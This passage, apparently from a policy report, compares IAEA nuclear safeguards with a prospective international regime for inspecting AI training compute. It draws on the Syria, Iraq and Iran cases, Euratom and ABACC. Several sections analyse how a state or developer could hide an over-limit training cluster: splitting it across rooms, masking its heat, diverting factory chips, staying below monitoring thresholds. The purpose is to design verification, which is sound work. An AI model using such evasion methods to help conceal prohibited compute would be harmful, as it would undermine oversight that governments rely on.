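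Syria's case took much longer. A site at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, became public knowledge only after Israel bombed a building there in September 2007 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the ruins. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Syria allowed one partial inspection, in June 2008, then repeatedly refused to let inspectors return or visit several other suspect sites. Samples from that inspection contained particles of man-made uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles.

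Syria had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors could not use complementary access. The agency could still have demanded a special inspection, but it never did and kept asking Syria to cooperate voluntarily. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009) urged the agency to make its requests legally binding, and the Board to find Syria in non-compliance if it still refused, in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*. An article on Syria from Harvard's Belfer Center traces part of the agency's reluctance to the early 1990s, when the Board decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". The only precedents were the inspection North Korea refused and a 1992 visit to Romania that the Romanian government had requested.

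The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, nearly four years after the bombing, and the matter then stalled until President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In July 2026, the new government told the agency that it had discovered undeclared nuclear material (Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The agency's September report confirmed that the bombed building was an unfinished reactor and that Syria had made its fuel domestically. The material included about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already made into fuel rods (Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Inspectors had never counted this uranium, which amounts to about seven significant quantities. A week after that report, the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws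 a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

A special inspection in 2009 probably would not have found the uranium, because a government that had bulldozed the ruins was unlikely to show inspectors the fuel. But a refusal would have given the Board grounds for a finding about two years earlier. The agency's reluctance to request one also weakened the tool, because the less often inspectors use it, the more each request looks like an accusation.

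On paper, the chemical weapons treaty gives inspectors stronger powers than IAEA safeguards do. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes its challenge inspections, which any member can demand and which can begin at 12 hours' notice. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Yet no member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement could copy this voting rule, but it would do better to make short-notice visits routine as well, with a fixed number each year, some of them chosen at random. A visit would then imply no accusation, and inspectors would not have to wait for a government willing to make one.

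### Relying on other countries' spies

In Iraq and North Korea, the agency depended on others to tell it where to look. The same was true at Natanz in Iran. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers with revealing the site, but an exiled opposition group announced it publicly, and how the group knew is still disputed. The agency's founding Statute invites members to share information they consider helpful, but does not oblige them to. The United States briefed the agency on Syria's reactor only in April 2008, seven months after Israel destroyed it. ElBaradei, still director general, complained that earlier information would have let inspectors establish the facts before the bombing.

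The objection to using intelligence is that governments choose what to hand over, often for their own reasons. They may also forbid the agency to show the original documents to the accused state, which then cannot answer them properly. Iran has long dismissed documents about its alleged weapons research as forgeries. That defence suits Iran, but some intelligence documents are forged. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency soon found they were fakes, partly because one carried the name of a minister who had left office years before.

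The Niger case supports checking intelligence more than refusing it. A tip can justify a visit, but a finding should rest on evidence that inspectors gathered themselves. In North Korea, inspectors' own samples had contradicted the declaration before they used the American images. Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad in 2018, and inspectors found the uranium particles there when they sampled the site the following year.

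This would be harder to arrange for AI. The United States and China would supply much of the intelligence and also have most of the data centres under inspection. Each would have reasons to accuse the other, and to withhold what it knew if sharing it would expose a source. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a separate layer of verification that a country may be able to use without anyone's cooperation, but that third parties find hard to check. An inspectorate would therefore need its own satellite images and analysts. It also could not confirm a tip by taking swipe samples, because computing leaves no particles behind.

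### How small a hidden cluster could be

Colossus 2 in Tennessee ranked first in Epoch AI's September 2026 list of the largest AI data centres, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Nobody could hide a site that large, but a developer could break the limit on training compute with a far smaller one. The earlier example of a 15-megawatt building assumed that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Dividing the limit by that yearly figure gives the number of chips in the smallest cluster that could reach the limit within a year.

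| Limit on training compute | Chips needed | Racks, at 72 chips each | Power | Colossus 2 is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 110 | 12 MW | 80 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 870 | 12 | 1.3 MW | 720 |

To reach 10^26 FLOP in three months, a developer would need a larger cluster, with about 32,000 chips and 48 megawatts of power. If chips did three times as much computation for the same power, the clusters in the table would need only 4 and 0.4 megawatts.

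Even the smaller cluster in the table uses far more electricity than the enrichment plant it corresponds to. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units, and modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours for each. That averages about 31 kilowatts over a year, less than a single rack of AI chips draws. So electricity use should reveal a hidden AI cluster more readily than a hidden enrichment plant.

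### Electricity, heat and buildings

A cluster that draws 100 megawatts usually needs its own substation and high-voltage line, which satellites can photograph and the electricity company has to plan for. If the site has its own gas turbines, it needs a large pipeline or constant fuel deliveries. A 12-megawatt cluster has a load closer to that of an ordinary factory. Placed at an aluminium smelter that used 500 megawatts, it would raise the site's electricity use by 2.4 per cent, and a government that owned both the smelter and the electricity company could hide the increase. A 1.3-megawatt cluster would use about as much electricity as a large office building.

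Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Thermal images from the American Landsat satellites, which anyone can download, resolve areas about 100 metres across. If a 12-megawatt cluster released its heat evenly over one such area, it would add 1,200 watts per square metre, somewhat more than the midday sun. A satellite would have a fair chance of detecting that at night, though fans would blow much of the heat away. A 1.3-megawatt cluster would add only about 130 watts per square metre. The owner could also make the heat harder to detect by piping it into a river or a district heating system, or by putting the cluster next to a steelworks.

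Construction is easier to see than heat, because large data centres have long halls with rows of chillers and backup generators. Many lawful data centres look the same, so an image of one proves little until inspectors compare it with a register. The smaller cluster needs no construction, because its twelve racks fit in one large room. Putting a data centre underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow, would hide the building but not the cables and cooling equipment that have to reach the surface.

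Analysts would very likely discover a site of 100 megawatts or more, but they would still have to determine what it is for. A site between about 10 and 100 megawatts would probably appear in their images, but they might not recognise it without a tip. Below 10 megawatts, a search by power and heat becomes doubtful, and at one megawatt it is close to hopeless. These boundaries are rough, and better thermal satellites would lower them. Baker and colleagues likewise count satellite images and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, which excludes the 870-chip cluster. If governments kept lowering the limit on compute, a hidden cluster could break it while remaining too small for these methods to find.

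A cheating state could also divide the larger cluster among ten rooms of about 800 chips each, so that no single site would stand out. Its engineers would need a training method that exchanges data between rooms only occasionally, and the run might be slower.

### Chips, suppliers and people

Chip records become more important as clusters get smaller, because even a twelve-rack cluster needs 870 advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could use a register to find out that chips were missing and who last had them, but not where they had gone. The register would also miss smuggled chips. By the central estimate, smugglers brought enough chips into China in 2024 for about 17 clusters of 7,900 chips each.

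Suppliers of other equipment could also help find undeclared sites, much as exporters of centrifuge parts do under the Additional Protocol. A cluster of 110 racks also needs network switches, liquid cooling and large transformers. If manufacturers reported their sales and governments reported what registered sites had bought, an inspectorate could look for equipment that had no declared destination. Transformers and pumps have too many other uses to be worth tracking, so the reports should focus on equipment made specifically for AI. A country that made its own chips and switches could keep all of its equipment out of these records.

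Insiders may be the best source of information about a small site. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A cluster of twelve racks might need only a handful of engineers, and a government could watch them closely. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An AI agreement would need a confidential way to reach the inspectorate from abroad. It would also need countries willing to take in whistleblowers and their families, who could put little trust in promises of protection by the government they had exposed.

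Inspectors who followed up a tip would also have to arrive quickly. Uranium particles can survive years of cleaning, but technicians could wipe a cluster's disks in hours and drive twelve racks away in one lorry. The power feeds and cooling pipes would show that a data centre had been there, but not what it had computed. The protocol's 24 hours' notice would be too long for a site that small. An inspectorate could request satellite images of the building as soon as it gave notice, so that there would at least be a record of any lorry leaving.

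### What an open-source database could find

Krawec rated the feasibility of a public database as high, largely because it needs neither a treaty nor access to any building. It could also be inexpensive to run. In the agency's own system, software ranks items by likely relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day reviewing entries for their countries. Krawec's version would label entries by company, model and hardware, and would also help researchers follow safety incidents.

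Krawec accepts that the database's coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete". It would be better for open countries such as the United States, where local newspapers, planning hearings and company filings reveal a good deal about data centres. China publishes less, and governments everywhere publish almost nothing about their military projects. The database could therefore make the most open country look like the worst offender. It would probably have missed the Syrian reactor, which was not public knowledge until Israel bombed it, and it would have included Natanz only after the exiles announced it.

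The IAEA also keeps its system internal. If an AI version were public, a developer with something to hide could look up what outsiders had noticed and adjust its plans. But open access would help researchers, and many mistakes would be corrected sooner. A sensible compromise would be to publish entries on known sites and share unconfirmed suspicions only with a smaller group.

The IAEA gets much of the value of its open sources by comparing them with states' declarations. No AI declarations exist yet, so for now the database would mostly list large, visible sites. It would still be worth building now, using planning applications, grid connections and dated satellite images as well as the model releases and patents that Krawec proposes. When governments submitted their first registers, inspectors could check them against a list of buildings, which the IAEA did not have for Iraq.

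## Deciding how much inspection each state receives

The IAEA has roughly 275 core inspectors for some 190 states, so it cannot look everywhere it would like to. An inspector counting fuel at a Canadian reactor is unavailable to follow up a suspicious purchase somewhere else. The agency used to avoid choosing between states by treating all plants of the same type alike. Since the 1990s it has gradually moved to a separate plan for each state, which makes better use of its inspectors but requires its staff to judge how much attention each country needs.

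### From rules for plants to plans for states

Under the old criteria, the type of plant and the material in it determined what inspectors did there and how often. Two identical reactors received the same visits if their governments had the same kind of agreement. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian ambassador, later called this system "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations" (*Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014).

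Under the criteria, inspectors also went where the most nuclear industry was, so they spent much of their time in Canada, Germany and Japan. The criteria did not cover undeclared plants like Iraq's.

From 2001 the agency relaxed the rules for states in which it had found no sign of hidden nuclear activities, an arrangement called integrated safeguards. For example, it could check spent fuel at many power reactors once a year instead of every three months. A state cannot use the plutonium in spent fuel without a reprocessing plant, so detecting a theft is less urgent if the agency is confident that no secret plant exists. Governments and the agency had agreed in principle to reward transparent states with fewer routine inspections, according to *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014).

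This reduction in inspections is justified only if the agency is right that the state has no secret reprocessing plant. If the agency is wrong, inspectors will be visiting spent fuel less often in a state that could secretly reprocess it.

In its report for 2004, the IAEA began using the term "state-level concept" for planning safeguards around a state as a whole, and it intended to extend the method to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In July 2024 it reported that by June it had written plans for 135 of these states, which held 97 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards in all such states, measured in significant quantities.

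### From possible routes to a list of visits

Each plan starts with an acquisition path analysis, which identifies the technically possible ways the state could get material for a bomb. *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, a report by American and Russian experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, gives the example of a state that has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium into other chemical forms. The state could take uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a second secret site.

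The agency sets an objective for detecting each step. Ordinary inspections can cover the conversion plant and the reactor. For the two secret steps, inspectors might take environmental samples at research sites, read the state's scientific publications and, if the state has an Additional Protocol, use complementary access. Analysts assess what the state could do and make no judgement about whether it intends to do it.

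Next, analysts estimate how long the whole path would take. The IAEA's August 2025 report describes a standard model of an undeclared plant. The model includes fixed times for processing one significant quantity and lists the industry, equipment and knowledge needed to build and run the plant. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define the standards. A path is near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if two to five years, and long term if more than five.

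The agency then sets a coverage goal for each path, which is how thoroughly it wants to be able to detect that path. Goals are highest for short paths that use separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or that misuse an enrichment or reprocessing plant. To meet the goal, the agency sets a performance target for each step of the path, considering which measures work and what they cost.

The targets can differ between steps because the state must evade detection at every one. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion at the conversion plant, 50 per cent at the reactor and 20 per cent at each of two secret sites. If these chances are independent, the state completes all four steps undetected 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of the time. The overall chance of detection is therefore 84 per cent, although the chance at any single step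 is at most 50 per cent. The agency can concentrate on the steps that are cheapest to check, provided that the state cannot find a path that avoids them.

A group of specialists assigned to the state then chooses which measures to use, how often and how intensively. It tries to cover several objectives in one trip, and part of the search for secret steps is desk work in Vienna. Several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The agency also consults the state authority, particularly about practical arrangements for field work.

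By June 2025 the agency had used this refined procedure to write or update plans for 45 states. The expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, with a limited increase in a few. The agency calls the results consistent and reproducible, which matters if analysts are to treat similar states alike. But the number of visits does not show whether inspectors have become more likely to detect violations. The agency also needed the plans to fit within its existing resources, so it was unlikely to conclude that it should inspect much more.

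All 45 states had already received the broader conclusion, so they are the ones the agency worries about least. The agency was still adapting the procedure for states without that conclusion or without an Additional Protocol, where deciding how much to inspect is harder.

### The dispute of 2012–2014

For years the agency described the state-level concept in its reports without much controversy. In 2012 several governments complained that nobody had explained it clearly, and some feared that it would lead to politically motivated conclusions. Hibbs reports that diplomats had heard three names that might or might not refer to the same thing. Some also wondered whether the investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods the agency would later use on all states.

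The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, asked for an explanation, and the IAEA responded with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Rockwood, who had worked in the agency's legal office, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the paper met with "a decidedly vitriolic response". Seven rounds of consultation followed in 2014, and the agency issued a second, much longer paper, *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

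Russia objected most forcefully. At a symposium in October 2014, Berdennikov accepted that the agency could use all relevant information, but wanted it to disclose the source of any information its inspectors had not collected and to defend that information openly before the Board. Otherwise, he argued, interested governments could feed it false allegations, and intelligence services could turn the safeguards department into "their branch".

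His other main target was the list of six "state-specific factors" that the agency uses in planning:

1. the state's safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about it
2. its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
3. the competence of its state authority
4. which safeguards measures the agency can use there
5. how well the state cooperates
6. the agency's experience of working in the state

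Berdennikov called the last two subjective because they rest on the opinion of the agency's staff. He also found the second so vague that almost anything could count as a related capability.

Russia had political reasons to press the point. Hibbs notes that President Putin had told his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend national interests more vigorously, and that former employees of American government laboratories had done much to shape the concept. Russia had also given the agency information about other countries when it suited its interests, including information about South Africa in the early 1990s. Hibbs still thought Russia's questions were good, as did some other governments. The record of the debate in IAEA (2014) shows Brazil proposing an extra paragraph on the subject.

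The demand for open disclosure would probably have ended most tips from governments, since few would share intelligence that the agency had to publish. The complaint about subjective factors is harder to dismiss. A government that delays an inspector's visa may be hiding something, or it may just process visas slowly. Specialists who tried to express factors such as cooperation in numbers concluded that they could not do so meaningfully.

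The agency responded with assurances that it would not claim new powers, consider political factors or shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. In 2015 the General Conference called for it to apply the concept strictly within existing agreements and in consultation with each state. That largely settled the argument. The agency finished updating its first 53 state plans in 2016, according to NTI.

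The refined procedure does more to address Russia's complaint. According to the 2025 report, coverage goals depend on a state's technical capabilities, its agreement and the agency's conclusion about it, so the agency can "differentiate between States without discrimination". Cooperation and past experience are not among these factors. Standard times also make it harder for an analyst to assume that one country's engineers would work faster than another's. Some judgement remains, because the agency's conclusion about a state is an assessment by its staff.

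The compromise still needs political support. In 2024 the IAEA's General Conference described the 2014 paper as the reference point for the state-level concept. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) quotes the Russian mission in Vienna as saying that in September 2026 the conference agreed on none of its five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards. Members therefore did not renew the guidance they had given in 2024. The mission did not blame the state-level concept, and inspectors' legal powers come from the safeguards agreements, so they do not depend on the resolution.

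### Did the reforms save inspectors' time?

The agency had to economise because its largest contributors wanted it to. In 1985 they recommended that its budget rise only with inflation. It has stayed close to that limit, apart from a few increases, such as after the Chernobyl accident. Safeguards now receive around €150 million a year from the regular budget. Governments also make voluntary contributions, which can pay for equipment, training and some experts but not for inspections.

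States do not always pay even their regular contributions on time. A machine-written news summary by AllMind put overdue contributions at roughly €135 million in late 2025, enough to endanger the IAEA's payroll.

Meanwhile, the work keeps growing, and the IAEA reports that Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, expects it to grow further as countries build nuclear power stations. Emergencies also add work. The office that monitored the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had more than 250 staff, most of them reassigned from other parts of the department, which did not permanently replace them. In 2021, inspectors spent 2,136 days in quarantine because of the pandemic, more than 14 per cent of all their days in the field.

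Integrated safeguards almost certainly saved time, but nobody knows exactly how much. Published estimates by safeguards specialists put the saving at about 5 per cent of all inspection days, and 20 per cent at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. A statistical analysis of the agency's figures since 1980 suggests a much larger saving, about 176 person-days a year for each additional state under integrated safeguards. For the 53 states that had them in 2014, that would be about 9,300 days a year, more than half of the roughly 15,000 days inspectors spent in the field in 2021.

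The specialists' estimates are more believable than the regression's, because the numbers of Additional Protocols, remote cameras and states under integrated safeguards all rose over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The regression also associates remote monitoring with more inspection, whereas the agency estimated that remote monitoring saved 277 person-days in 2010. When the analysis counted inspections instead of days, most of the savings were no longer statistically clear. States also usually go through several years of extra scrutiny before they qualify for fewer visits.

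Much of the saving comes from making visits unpredictable. Suppose a state has 20 similar reactors, and inspectors visit each one every three months, making 80 visits a year. They could instead attend one yearly stocktaking at each reactor and make ten more visits at short notice, choosing the reactor at random each time, for a total of 30 visits. Each reactor would have only a 40 per cent chance of a random visit during the year, but its operator could never rule out a visit at any given time.

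The agency expects better random selection and new technology to save more inspection effort. For instance, software that reviews surveillance images is now approved for use at seven Canadian facilities, where inspectors used to spend much longer looking through the images themselves.

### Hiring people who could inspect AI

An AI inspectorate would have a harder time finding staff than the IAEA or the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University) reports that inspectors at those two bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear inspectors also have fewer private employers to choose from, whereas the companies under inspection would be eager to hire good AI inspectors. The OPCW adds to its own staffing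 problem by limiting most staff to seven years, which forces people out when they have just become experienced.

Technicians could do most of the work, such as counting chips, checking seals and reading power meters, but recognising a forged training record would take a senior AI engineer. Employing a hundred of them would cost $50 million a year at the bottom of the industry's pay range and $300 million at the top. The higher figure is well above what the IAEA spends on safeguards from its regular budget.

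Licence fees could cover the lower figure. A site with a million chips at $30,000 each contains $30 billion of hardware, and a yearly fee of 0.1 per cent would pay for 60 specialists at $500,000 each. Governments should collect the fees and pass them on, so that the inspectorate would not lose income by refusing a licence. Inspectors would also need a waiting period before joining a company they had inspected, though this would make the job less attractive.

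Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying first on continuous monitoring, which would require fewer of the scarce specialists. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that the staff of international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other did. In their proposal, an unusual reading could trigger a visit automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. However, a developer that knew the threshold for a visit could stay just below it.

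### Dividing 100 days among three developers

In a hypothetical example, an inspectorate has 100 inspection days a year for three licensed developers, and the limit on training compute is 10^26 FLOP. Developer A has a million chips at one site. Developer B rents 50,000 chips in equal numbers from four cloud providers. Developer C has only 2,000 chips, but they are next to a chip factory that its parent company owns. Every chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40 per cent of that speed.

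The inspectorate ranks the ways each developer could secretly reach the limit. A could use a tenth of its chips and finish in 29 days. B would need 58 days with all its chips working together across the four clouds. C would need about four years with its own chips. But if the factory wrote off 3,000 working chips a month as rejects, C would have 15,000 more after five months and could finish in about 11 months altogether.

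Faster paths receive higher detection goals. The inspectorate also estimates the chance that one day of inspection would expose each violation. At A, that chance is 5 per cent. After 45 days of inspection, the chance of having missed the violation is 0.95^45, or just under 10 per cent, which meets a detection goal of 90 per cent.

| Path | Time needed | Detection goal | Chance of detection per day | Inspection days |
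|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misuses a tenth of its chips | 29 days | 90% | 5% | 45 |
| B combines its four clouds | 58 days | 70% | 4% | 30 |
| C adds chips from the factory | 11 months | 50% | 3% | 23 |
| C uses only its declared chips | 4 years | 20% | 12% | 2 |

A therefore gets 45 days, B 30 and C 25. Splitting the days equally among the six computing sites would give B about 67, just because its chips are in four buildings. Splitting them in proportion to the number of chips would give A 95 and C none, although C's factory is the one place where chips could disappear before anyone registered them.

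The path-based division depends heavily on the estimates. If a day of inspection at A had a 4 per cent chance of success instead of 5, A would need 57 days. A government that wanted fewer inspections could dispute that percentage point for months. The inspectorate could have experts from rival countries agree on standard values in advance, as the IAEA did for its model plant.

It would also have to redo the analysis often. If the limit fell to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, A would need about three days to reach it, B about six, and C's own small cluster five months instead of four years. Nuclear paths take years partly because somebody has to build a plant, whereas these developers already have their chips.

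The timing of visits matters as much as their number. A's 29-day run would fit between two monthly visits if A knew the dates. Twelve visits on random days would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one during the run. Raising that to 90 per cent would take 28 random visits, and inspectors would still have to recognise the run when they arrived. At a site like A's, they therefore have to rely mainly on continuous monitoring.

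### Making past conduct count

Now suppose that B hid a training run two years ago, while A and C have clean records. The inspectorate raises its detection goal for B from 70 to 90 per cent, which takes 57 days instead of 30. If the extra 27 days come from A, A keeps only 18, and the chance of catching A falls from 90 to 60 per cent. Raising B's goal only to 80 per cent would take ten days from A and lower the chance of catching A to 83 per cent.

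B's government would object much as Berdennikov did. The inspectorate's own staff would decide what counted as bad conduct, perhaps including late reports or unfriendly meetings, and they might mark down developers from an unpopular country more often. Another objection is technical. Under the new division, A would receive much weaker inspection as a reward for good behaviour, even though its chips are as fast as before and it still has the fastest path.

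Ignoring a proven violation would be just as hard to defend, because a developer that has cheated once has shown it is willing to cheat. The inspectorate could count conduct only after a formal finding, which would give B a specific ruling to challenge, and only for a fixed number of years. It could also charge B for the 27 extra days instead of taking them from A, which would keep its 45 days.

A rule like this might discourage developers from reporting their own mistakes, so minor incidents that a developer reports promptly should not add inspection days. That leniency should not cover forbidden training runs, because a developer could finish the run, keep the model and confess when it heard that inspectors were coming.

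## Sharing inspection with regional bodies and rivals

An inspectorate that is short of staff can let another body do some of the work. The IAEA does this in the European Union, where Euratom, a regional organisation, has stronger powers over companies than the IAEA, and in Argentina and Brazil, two former rivals whose inspectors check each other's plants. In AI, the EU, which already regulates developers, could take a role like Euratom's, and the United States and China, which have most of the developers, could inspect each other's as Argentina and Brazil do.

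### Euratom's powers over companies

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature. Europe was short of energy and wanted uranium from the United States, which would sell it only if it stayed in civilian use and remained traceable. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, adds in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that inspection also seemed a way to keep Germany from building nuclear weapons. The Commission, the EU's executive, runs Euratom's inspection system.

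Euratom legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium that companies in its member states produce or import for civilian use. But the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the companies an unlimited right to use up the material, and they take any gain or loss in its value. A power company therefore buys and burns fuel much as it would elsewhere. Euratom's ownership matters mainly in legal arguments. In 1978, for example, the European Court of Justice reasoned that any loss or misuse of the material concerned Euratom because Euratom owned it.

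Euratom's direct powers have more practical effect. Operators send their design information and accounts straight to the Commission and only notify their government. Under the Euratom treaty, the Commission consults a government about each inspector only once, before that inspector's first assignment in the country. After that, the inspector has access "at all times" to the places, data and people that the inspection requires. If somebody refuses entry, the Commission asks the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The IAEA can only take a refusal to its Board, because no court has jurisdiction over its disputes with states.

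Euratom's rules also apply in France, the EU's only nuclear-weapon state, which does not have to accept IAEA inspection. Euratom exempts material that France is processing or storing for defence and inspects the rest. France accepted this before its first nuclear test in 1960, when it had less to protect.

The Commission can also punish a company without going through its government. The penalties, in rising order, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the removal of nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the court decides otherwise. Mildenstein lists seven warnings and one case of administration between 1990 and 2006, and mentions another warning in 2021. The company put under administration was ANF Lingen, a German fuel manufacturer, after it shipped nuclear material to its American parent company in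 May 1990 without declaring the export beforehand. Administrators ran only the company's safeguards work, from August to December.

The 2021 warning came after IAEA inspectors, using complementary access, found nuclear material that a research centre at a Portuguese university had listed in its books as used up, discarded or sent to waste. The IAEA, which had the wider right of access in this case, took no action against the country. The European Commission used Euratom's power to penalise and warned the centre for failing to keep reliable accounts.

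The Commission has imposed nine penalties since 1990, which may mean that operators mostly comply or that the Commission is reluctant to punish them. Euratom has also worked under easy conditions, because its members share a court and a market, and none is known to have defied it while building a bomb.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which took effect on 6 July 2025, reduces the reporting requirements for companies with small amounts of nuclear material. It also requires operators of some complex plants to plan for safeguards at the design stage, which is voluntary in most of the world. In announcing the regulation, the European Commission (2025) cited a 2022 evaluation which found that the 2005 rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology had changed. Most of the new reporting forms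 apply only from October 2028, six years after that evaluation, according to the website of VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator. With threefold progress a year, an AI compute limit left unchanged for six years would end up 729 times too high.

### One job, one person

The IAEA began inspecting Euratom members that had no nuclear weapons under an agreement called INFCIRC/193, which took effect in 1977. Euratom already inspected their plants, so the agreement required the IAEA to take account of Euratom's work and avoid unnecessary duplication. But the IAEA also had to reach its own conclusions, because countries outside Europe had little reason to rely on Europe's inspections of itself.

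In practice, the IAEA and Euratom duplicated a great deal of work. At plants with natural or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, to watch Euratom's inspectors work. At enrichment plants and plants handling fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams.

In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European energy commissioner agreed on a new partnership based on the principle "one job, one person". One inspector does a task for both bodies, and quality checks let each body rely on the result, though each still decides what evidence it needs. They also share laboratories, training and equipment, and use instruments instead of people where they can.

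Some friction remains over short-notice inspections. Euratom must take part in certain random inspections that the IAEA announces only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so it keeps inspectors on standby. The IAEA has also made some unannounced visits alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. Mildenstein urges caution about applying the one-person principle without Euratom, because the legal basis is complicated. Still, an international inspectorate needs to make some visits that its regional partner does not know about in advance, or it cannot tell whether the partner is doing its job.

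The Additional Protocol, in force in the EU since 2004, made the relationship between the IAEA and Euratom more awkward. It covers activities outside Euratom's powers, such as research without nuclear material, so governments report on those directly to the IAEA. The IAEA's separate plans for each state also fit poorly with Euratom's treatment of its members as a single territory.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

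In the 1980s neither Argentina nor Brazil belonged to the NPT, and each had secretly developed uranium enrichment, Argentina at Pilcaniyeu and Brazil at Iperó. Bandarra (2025) reports in *“A verification cotton” between crystals* that Brazil's air force also studied nuclear explosives, and that a small group of Argentine officers had pursued a plutonium bomb until 1983.

Early proposals for cooperation failed because Argentina and Brazil were quarrelling over dams on the Paraná river. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until that dispute was settled. Three years later an American congressman, Paul Findley, proposed that the two countries inspect each other's plants. Argentina liked the idea, but Brazil dismissed it as the initiative of "an individual citizen".

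Argentina and Brazil settled their dam dispute in 1979, and their foreign ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both countries were still under military rule. Brazil then quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, the year Argentina proposed a bilateral system of control. President José Sarney of Brazil toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited Brazil's plant at Iperó in 1988. The visits could not establish how much uranium either plant had enriched, but they made it much harder for either military to treat its plant as a secret from the other country. Resistance from Brazil's armed forces kept Sarney from going further.

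Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, shut down the secret weapons work and in September 1990 threw a symbolic spade of lime onto a planned nuclear test site. That November, Brazil and Argentina announced a common system of accounts, which their experts had spent about a year drafting. The experts had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly, but the negotiators realised that any discrepancy could then become a dispute between the two governments. So in July 1991 they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system and act as a buffer between the two governments.

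*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) explains that Argentine experts still inspect Brazilian plants and vice versa. These experts work in their own country's nuclear industry and serve ABACC only during missions, so they know the technology well and the agency does not have to employ them all year. ABACC has no laboratory, so each country's samples may go to the other for analysis. In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs, using 889 inspector-days. Its budget is about $5 million a year, which the two countries share equally.

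In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that took effect in 1994. It put all nuclear material in both countries under the equivalent of comprehensive IAEA safeguards before either had joined the NPT, a treaty both considered discriminatory. ABACC's current secretary, Marco Marzo, recalled that IAEA inspectors at first doubted whether the newly created ABACC could do technical verification, and that persuading them took three years. The IAEA still verifies material in both countries itself.

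### Why neither country has an Additional Protocol

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' positions on nuclear weapons, lists Brazil as having no Additional Protocol and urges Argentina to conclude one. At the NPT Review Conference in 2026, Brazil argued that protocols are voluntary, that nobody may make them a condition for exercising treaty rights, and that existing arrangements like ABACC provide credible assurance. Brazil also has secrets to protect, including details of its submarine programme and the centrifuges it keeps behind screens at Resende. It has long objected to new obligations while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Argentina has generally seemed less opposed, but signing without Brazil would strain a system that depends on treating both countries equally.

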